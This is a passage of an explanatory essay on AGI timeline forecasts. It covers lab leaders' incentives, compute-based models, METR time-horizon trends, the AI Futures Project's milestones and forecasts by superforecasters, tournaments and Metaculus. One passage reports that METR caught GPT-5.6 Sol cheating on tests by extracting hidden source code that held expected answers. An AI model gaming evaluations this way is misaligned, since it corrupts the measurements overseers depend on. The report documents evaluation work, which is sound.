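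Some prominent insiders expect a longer wait. In September 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has co-founded a company that takes a different approach, so he too has a commercial interest in this view. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. One missing ability he named was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience after its training ends. Hassabis names the same gap, as Tom's Guide reports, but expects AGI six or seven years sooner.

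In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had advanced more slowly than he had expected. His company, Meta, builds such agents and gains nothing by saying their progress is slow, so he probably meant it.

### Belief or salesmanship

Many people discount company leaders' forecasts because the leaders profit from predicting early dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them "outrageously motivated" to name the shortest timeline possible and compares them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco. Predicting an early date can help a company attract investors, recruit researchers and get into the news. A start-up founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to manage investors' expectations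 to do it.

The timing of some statements supports this suspicion. Amodei made his prediction about disease in a video for investors, shortly before Anthropic offered shares worth an expected total of about $58 billion to $64 billion. According to Kalinic, Amodei had written in August that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive. OpenAI published its plan with the March 2028 date on the day it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, as 新智元 points out.

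But the same leaders also publicly warn about their products. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts whether society is mature enough to handle powerful AI, and in September he called on the whole industry to slow down. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. The comparison with tobacco executives fails on this point, because they spent decades denying that their product was dangerous.

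Warnings don't prove that the people giving them are sincere, though. Saying that a product may soon be smarter than its makers also advertises it, and an industry-wide slowdown hurts a leading company less than slowing down alone. Anthropic was developing models about twice as fast as before in the weeks when Amodei made his appeal. Hassabis has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. His aim may be admirable, but it gives him a reason to sound more certain than he is.

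Leaders' private remarks, and those they made before they had anything to sell, are better evidence of what they believe. As a doctoral student in 2007, Amodei told a friend that the singularity, the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, would arrive by 2040. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan* attributes the story to The New York Times. If the friend remembers correctly, Amodei believed AI would surpass human intelligence long before he could profit from saying so, though the date he gave then was much later than the one he gives now.

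Anthropic's internal estimates also look more like sincere belief than hype. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a company report from August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. A company trying to exaggerate would have told the public "about two". But Anthropic may have had a different reason to keep the number down. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the speed-up her colleagues measured crosses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

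Actions that involve a sacrifice are also evidence of what people expect, if the decision to act depends on the date. OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security after one of its models was involved in a security incident. This suggests real worry about security but is little evidence of what the company expects by 2028. A bet would be better evidence. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on Musk's forecasts and got no reply. That is only weak evidence that Musk doubts them, since someone so rich might ignore such an offer however confident he was.

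The most useful comparison would be with people who have seen the same evidence but no longer gain from forecasting an early date. The four former laboratory researchers in Field and colleagues' study come closest. They had mixed views on whether the path to automated AI research is clear, while most current laboratory staff thought it was. Four people are far too few to support a conclusion, and some may still own shares. A larger survey could ask former staff for dates and probabilities, and record when they left and whether they had sold their shares. If their dates matched those of current staff, financial incentives would be a poor explanation for the early forecasts. The forecasts could still be too early, because people who join these companies tend to expect rapid progress before they arrive.

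## Dates calculated from measured trends

Hassabis brought the late end of his range for AGI forward from 2035 to 2029 in ten months, and outsiders can't tell which of his assumptions changed. Trend modellers try to avoid this problem by stating their assumptions, so that critics can change them and recalculate the date. In 2025, for example, Eli Lifland accepted some of an outside critic's objections to the model behind *AI 2027* and agreed to revise its write-up. Sarma and colleagues think such checks are too rare, and want people independent of the modellers to challenge the assumptions and compare the models' past outputs with what happened.

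### Matching computers to the brain

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how fast a computer must be to match the brain. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he calculated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

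The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the brain's connections instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil still expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. He assumed that computing power per dollar would double every year, which would make up a 200-fold difference in less than eight years.

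Both men calculated when computers would be fast enough and assumed that someone would have written the right program by then. High-end graphics cards for home computers are now about as fast as Moravec thought necessary, but no one has yet written a program that can do an electrician's job.

Ajeya Cotra dealt with the missing program in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In modern AI, a training process finds the program, and larger training runs generally find better ones. Cotra therefore asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford it. Her model has four main inputs:

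- the computation that such a training run would need with the methods of 2020;
- the rate at which better methods reduce that need, by half every two to three years;
- the price of computation, which halves every 2.5 years;
- the most that a developer would spend, which starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

A developer can afford the training run in the first year $t$ for which

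$$S(t) \times H(t) \;\ge\; R \times 2^{-(t-2020)/a}$$

where $S(t)$ is the spending in dollars, $H(t)$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, $R$ is the computation needed in 2020, and $a$ is the number of years in which better methods halve it.

$R$ is by far the least certain input. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person who learns for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, would then use 10²⁴ operations, which is her lowest anchor. Her highest, 10⁴¹, is an estimate of the total computation in all our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which project how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's power would need.

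If better methods halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, the largest requirement $R$ that a developer's budget covers grows tenfold about every two and a half years, or every four years once spending reaches its limit. Each extra factor of ten in $R$ delays the date by roughly two and a half to four years, and the two extreme anchors are 17 factors of ten apart. By comparison, if the price of computation halved every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, the largest $R$ the budget covers in 2050 would be about ten times smaller.

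Together, the other inputs can still change the date substantially. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' predictions from a 2022 tournament, leaving her distribution for $R$ unchanged. The table shows the chance that a developer could afford the training run.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | about 8% | about 46% | about 78% |
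| Superforecasters', 2022 | about 3% | about 20% | about 61% |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance reaches about 35% in 2070 and 50% in the late 2080s. Cotra's own median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

The superforecasters didn't believe even the slower version of the model. When the organisers asked them directly, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labour or would transform the world comparably. They gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by then. Both events differ from being able to afford a training run, which explains part of the gap from 35%. The rest probably comes from doubts about Cotra's figure for $R$ or about the assumption that the system will follow soon after the training run becomes affordable.

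Cotra warned that her model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, since data, testing or regulation may cause delays, and underestimates it for the distant future, when researchers may have found another way to build it. She also noted that HLMI is harder to achieve than transformative AI, which could transform the economy while people still did some of the work. Transformative AI could therefore arrive by the date her model gives while electricians, for example, are still in demand.

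### What a time horizon measures

AI systems can now do enough useful work for researchers to measure their progress directly. METR gives AI models a set of mostly software tasks and pays skilled people to do the same tasks against the clock. Training a simple image or text classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, for example. The analysts then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs:

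$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The parameter $b$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a $b$ of about 0.6, and on that curve the model's 95% horizon would be under two minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar for a tool people have to rely on. Raising the bar to 80% delays the date less than one might expect, because the 80% chart has the same general shape. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about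 3.4 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, which amounts to a delay of 14 months at four months a doubling. Requiring 99% would add a much longer delay, but METR has too little data at that level to estimate it.

METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, using models released since 2019. The more recent trend gives about four months, but the measurements behind it have become less certain as models have improved. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

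By May 2026 METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A month later, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the two figures equals about a year and a half of progress.

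*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November, when METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about one working week. Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months.

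### From three hours to a working month

Suppose that the best model of May 2026 had an 80% horizon of three hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double

$$\log_2\frac{167}{3} \approx 5.8$$

times. At four months a doubling this takes 23 months, until about April 2028. At seven months it takes 41, until late 2029. An error in the starting figure matters less. If the true horizon in May 2026 was only 90 minutes, one more doubling makes up for it.

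The calculation assumes that every doubling takes equally long. The next table starts with a doubling time of four months and shows how the dates change if each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. It also gives dates for a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Length of each doubling | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter each time | November 2027 | mid-2028 |
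| Constant | April 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 10% longer each time | autumn 2028 | early 2031 |

The three curves would have been hard to tell apart over the first two or three doublings, so present data can't show which is right. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in about September 2029. An infinite horizon might describe a system whose success no longer depended on the length of the task.

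Opinion on this milestone has shifted quickly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, considered 80% success on one-month tasks unlikely by the start of 2028. The constant four-month trend now reaches that level only a few months after that date.

A model that met the target would succeed four times out of five at a software task that takes a person a month, but it might be unable to do any manual work. METR's set includes no manual tasks, such as pulling cable through a wall, and robots may improve at a different rate from software agents.

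The result also leaves out much office work. Lee notes that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that the goal may change along the way. In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

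The measured trends also leave out cost, although the definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people. METR has tested cost separately by giving six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human volunteers needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The best AI model was better value than people, but only up to a budget of about $3,300.

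### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to cover more of the route to general AI. Its best-known members are Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They forecast a series of milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if the alternative were to keep all its human software engineers.
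- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

None of the three includes manual work.

The original version of the Project's current model dated the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons. The modellers came to see this as a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. In August 2026 they added two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They prefer uplift, and a simple version of the calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

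$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_0-1}$$

$T$ is the time until an Automated Coder, $d$ is the doubling time, $u_0$ is today's uplift and $u_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift at which the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives about 21 months, or roughly May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months. But if present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound based on a METR study, the date would be almost two years later.

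The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling about every two months. The modellers lengthened this to about three and a half months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys are also hard to compare because the first figure is a median from a group chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean.

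The full model adds feedback, so that progress speeds up as AI takes over more coding and research, which in turn speeds up further automation. Growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers also affects the pace. Each author then adjusts the model's output by judgement. Brendan Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, mainly because of things the model might have missed.

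Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have moved in both directions. The table covers several milestones, and only forecasts of the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Runaway AI progress | 2027 | – |
| April 2025 | Runaway AI progress (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| About January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
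| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

When the team began writing *AI 2027*, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, his median had moved to 2028. The team kept the earlier date because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year and because the scenario would have been annoying to change, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. A new model at the end of 2025 put full automation of coding about three years later than its predecessor had, mostly because the modellers had become less optimistic about how much AI was speeding up research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead responded to press coverage of the change in *Clarifying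 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), saying that their own medians had shifted gradually.

The dates moved earlier again in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about the threshold, and with a doubling time of four months it brings the date about six months closer.

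Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the newest forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The companies may well slow it, given the pauses of 2026, so a forecast of what will actually happen should have later dates.

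The biggest reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. This is about what results from attributing to AI 80% of the increase in METR's central estimate, which was a 1.9-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of AI causing a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4%.

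### Where the critics and the modellers differ

The parts of the November forecast that use the 1.7 figure are only as reliable as METR's estimate. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions put the total speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's figure is 1.4 when all developers' models are included, which lowers AI's contribution to about 1.3 if AI is still credited with 80% of the increase. Infobae reports that METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

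The modellers reply that several methods give similar dates. Their simple projections put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they run the full model and keep only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027. But these methods share much of their evidence. Most rely on METR's study of Anthropic, surveys of AI company staff or Anthropic's own account of how much research it has automated, so an error about Anthropic would affect several of the dates. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 also treats an uncertain measurement as if it were known. The model's probability for that result was less than 4%, which is a reason to doubt the model and some reason to doubt the measurement too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

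In August the modellers had also been somewhat reassured that their three ways of dating the Automated Coder agreed. They acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choice of numbers, though they had mostly chosen them before looking at the results. Even within the group, forecasts depend heavily on judgement. One member wrote for the AI Futures Project that, apart from the model's stated parameters, the biggest difference from Kokotajlo over the Automated Coder was probably "a pure vibes-level difference". FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other contributors did.

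The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trends are misleading. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. In that data, models manage much shorter tasks than on METR's chart, and OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart's trend. He concludes that the gap between the chart and the companies' data is widening every month.

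Whether the gap is widening matters more than how large it is now. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also puts horizons on typical tasks at AI companies below those on METR's set, by a factor of two or three, but finds that the gap isn't growing rapidly. A constant factor of three would delay any date by 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. If Naam is right that real work follows a slower trend, the delay keeps growing, and the April 2028 date for month-long tasks could be years too early for ordinary work. Redwood finds a larger gap in the other direction for software tasks that are especially easy to check, with horizons about 20 times as long. A forecast therefore depends on which kind of task the remaining work resembles.

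The Project has answered this criticism mainly by giving more weight to coding uplift and revenue, which reflect work that people do and pay for. But uplift is hard to measure, and the modellers concede that revenue also depends on factors besides capability, such as how much computing power a company devotes to its customers. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less than OpenAI has. The most alarming recent forecast is therefore based mainly on data from one company and the main criticism of it on data from two others, and AI may really be advancing at different speeds at these companies.

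Either side's trend could also slow. METR saw no evidence that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident. Lifland's own dates are later than the model's, partly because good training data may run short. Halstead suggests that models' poor judgement or failure to do what people intend could hold back coding, even as their technical skill grows. If models improve more slowly in these respects than in technical skill, the uplift trend would flatten before an Automated Coder arrived.

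## What trained forecasters and forecasting platforms say

Every trend model relies partly on its authors' judgement. Judgement can be tested on questions that resolve quickly, and superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well on such questions. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AGI, defined to cover only non-physical work, in 2047. Users of the website Metaculus, who were not selected for accuracy, expected AGI under their own definition in 2030.

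### The case for generalists

Most superforecasters earned the title in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one of those years. The rest qualified through a public website, Good Judgment Open. In any large contest some people reach the top by luck, and their scores drop the next year. Research that Murphy and colleagues cite found that superforecasters stayed accurate from year to year, which is good evidence of skill. Nobody has selected a group of AI researchers or founders for forecasting accuracy in this way.

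Generalists also tend to start from base rates, or how often similar things happened in the past. An insider impressed by a new model may forget how often impressive demonstrations led to no further progress. A superforecaster's career also doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

Superforecasters also spent more time on their forecasts. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each set of five or six questions, while the median expert spent 44. The superforecasters spent roughly 16 minutes on each question, compared with perhaps a minute or two for respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

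Obstacles outside the laboratory account for some of that time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panellist explains why he expects driverless taxis to spread more slowly than the average expert does. He compares AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to satisfy regulators city by city. This is a good reason to expect widespread use to come late, but a weaker reason to expect the technology to be invented late.

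The superforecasters' record, though, comes mostly from questions that resolved within months or a few years, so they could regularly learn from the results. They have had no such feedback on their AGI forecasts. A base rate also requires a set of similar cases, and it is unclear which cases resemble AGI. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, one team traced most of its internal disagreement to this choice, and skill at short-term forecasting doesn't settle who was right. Members with early dates extrapolated from the newest models, while members with late dates looked back on some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI.

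Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether the people who answer short-range AI questions most accurately differ from others in their long-range views. The results would show what these people believe about the 2040s, but not whether they are accurate that far ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months of 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophes and the developments that might cause them. Participants worked first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded good forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

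Organisers can't wait until 2060 to pay the winners of a forecasting tournament, so they need another way to score distant questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other capable forecasters will answer. This gives them a reason to think hard, but they can all still score well if they share the same mistake.

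The organisers defined advanced AI as a single system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine;
- answer questions competently across many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set at job interviews;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play.

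None of these tests requires a body. 80,000 Hours describes the tournament's definition as the one Metaculus uses, but Metaculus requires a robot test instead of the Atari game.

The organisers also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| Group | Advanced AI: 50% date | 5% to 95% range | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
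| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI only | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts estimated when advanced AI would arrive, and just nine of those experts specialised in AI. The 9% is the median of five people's answers, so it is one person's forecast.

Naming Bostrom as judge avoids an argument over what AGI means, but it makes the forecast depend partly on how hard he is to persuade. One team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles. The question also tests the two groups unevenly. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, that will favour the AI specialists over the superforecasters by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

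The superforecasters' 2060 date is for a system that can pass the four tests, not one that can do most human jobs. In the survey after the tournament, they gave AI only a 13% chance of replacing human labour or changing the world comparably by 2070, while the experts gave it 25%. The survey had a different number of respondents and, unlike the tournament, didn't reward accuracy, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap between the tournament and survey forecasts. Both groups seem to have thought that a system could pass the four tests decades before it could do everyone's work.

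Teams with late dates for advanced AI stressed that one system had to pass all four tests. One team noted that nobody had a commercial reason to build a machine with exactly those abilities, so the first system to pass might be a far more capable one that did so as a by-product. Others thought current methods would stop producing progress and a breakthrough would be needed, and it is very hard to predict when one will happen. Teams with early dates pointed to the language models of 2022 and to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger versions of existing systems would be enough.

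The groups still disagreed after four months of argument, and Hadshar reports that they disagreed more about AI than about anything else in the tournament. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the superforecasters' short-range forecasts have since proved wrong, such as those on growth in the computing power used for training. The Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of near-term accuracy in September 2025.

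### A standing panel

In LEAP, which began in June 2025, the same people answer new questions every month and some old ones again. The first three rounds included 339 experts, whom the organisers chose as the sort of people policymakers would consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters also took part. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations.

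More than half of these experts are economists or policy specialists, so many of them count as outsiders. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the four kinds of expert, which suggests that working in the AI industry doesn't necessarily lead people to forecast early dates. But only 20 of the 339 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel provides little evidence about laboratory staff. Most of the experts rejected the laboratory leaders' dates of 2026 to 2029.

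The participants differed from the wider group invited. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and whose members have long worried about AI. Leading AI laboratories employed 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented groups, the main results barely changed. This weighting corrects for traits they could observe, but people who volunteer for a monthly AI survey may also differ in ways nobody recorded.

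The panel's AGI dates, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, come from its eighth round, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median estimate of the chance of such agreement was 80% in each group. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039.

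These are forecasts of when a panel will recognise AGI, which could be later than when a company builds it. Critics dispute how to interpret LEAP questions that ask members to predict the panel's own verdict. The organisers have committed to running the surveys for at least three years, so the panel may no longer exist in 2047 to give a verdict.

### From 14 years later to three years earlier

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts', but in LEAP it was three years earlier. Part of this reversal must come from differences between the two exercises' questions and participants, so it can't be explained entirely by the superforecasters changing their minds after ChatGPT while the experts didn't.

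The LEAP definition is much harder to meet than the tournament's. A system could hold a convincing two-hour conversation and learn an Atari game without outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. The experts may therefore have become more optimistic about AI even though their forecast moved from 2046 to 2050.

The condition attached to the LEAP dates has the opposite effect, making them earlier. It excludes futures in which the panel doesn't recognise AGI before 2100, while the tournament's dates had to allow for AGI arriving very late or never. If the experts' chance grows evenly between 2050 and 2065, their unconditional 50% date is about 2057. If the superforecasters' curve has a similar shape, their date would be around 2054, so it has probably moved about six years earlier rather than 13, though on a harder question. The condition can't explain why the order of the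 two groups reversed, because both put the chance of meeting it at 80%.

Differences between the two groups of experts could explain the reversal. The tournament's experts were a few dozen people who had volunteered to discuss existential risk for four months, and that subject attracts people who expect powerful AI soon. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, and the organisers weighted the results to limit the influence of effective altruists. If LEAP's experts had entered the 2022 tournament, they might have given a later date than 2046.

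The best evidence that superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did comes from LEAP, where the Institute asked the same people the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise of 0.20 points to 8.06, though the superforecasters still expected slightly less impact. They also expected AI models to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. These answers would make sense if the superforecasters expect capable AI fairly soon but slow adoption afterwards.

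The present three-year gap is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' own 25% and 75% dates, so the order could easily reverse again. The main thing to explain is why the 14-year gap closed. People can also give similar dates for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier LEAP round in which the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, but participants' written explanations conflicted. Some thought the boom in data centres was a bubble, while others thought AI agents would greatly increase companies' revenue without any growth in staff.

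### A robot, a model car and 1,900 forecasters

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and about 1,900 people have answered its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each user draws a probability curve over possible dates. The site combines the curves, giving recent ones more weight, and displays the date at which the combined probability reaches 50%.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces the full criteria. A single system must:

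- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that may include images and audio;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

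The system must also be unified enough to, for example, report on its progress as it builds the car. One successful demonstration is enough to pass the robot test. The whole question can resolve without any demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria, or if the question's author and two AI experts he selects decide by majority vote that it does.

The model car is the only explicit test of physical skill in any of these forecasts. Assembling it takes dexterity, but the parts are made to fit and come with instructions. An electrician in an old house has to work out where the cables run before touching anything, and a mistake could start a fire. The Metaculus date is therefore much more relevant to when a machine could do one intricate manual task than to when it could take over manual jobs.

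Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), with simpler tests and no robot. Its introduction cited surveys of AI researchers, including one in which half the respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2040. Teams in the 2022 tournament also cited the AI Impacts surveys, Ajeya Cotra's model and Metaculus. So when generalists and insiders agree, the generalists may partly be repeating insiders' views.

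The forecast date for the main question is now about 40 years earlier than it was in 2020. The table's 2022 figure comes from Hadshar, and its 2020 and February 2026 figures come from 80,000 Hours.

| When | 25% date | 50% date | Years to the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 | 50 |
| 31 October 2022 | – | 2040 | about 18 |
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | 5 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | 7 |
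| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | 7 |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | 4 |

About 30 years of that 40-year drop came before ChatGPT existed. A tournament team wrote in 2022 that the date had dropped by 15 years "in recent months" as companies released a series of surprising language and image models. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys shifted their forecast by 13 years only afterwards. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so they may simply have responded sooner to the same news.

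The forecast date has moved both earlier and later since early 2025, as one would expect if forecasters respond promptly to news. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify by October 2026. None has qualified, but this counts only slightly against their forecast because they gave a 75% chance that none would by then.

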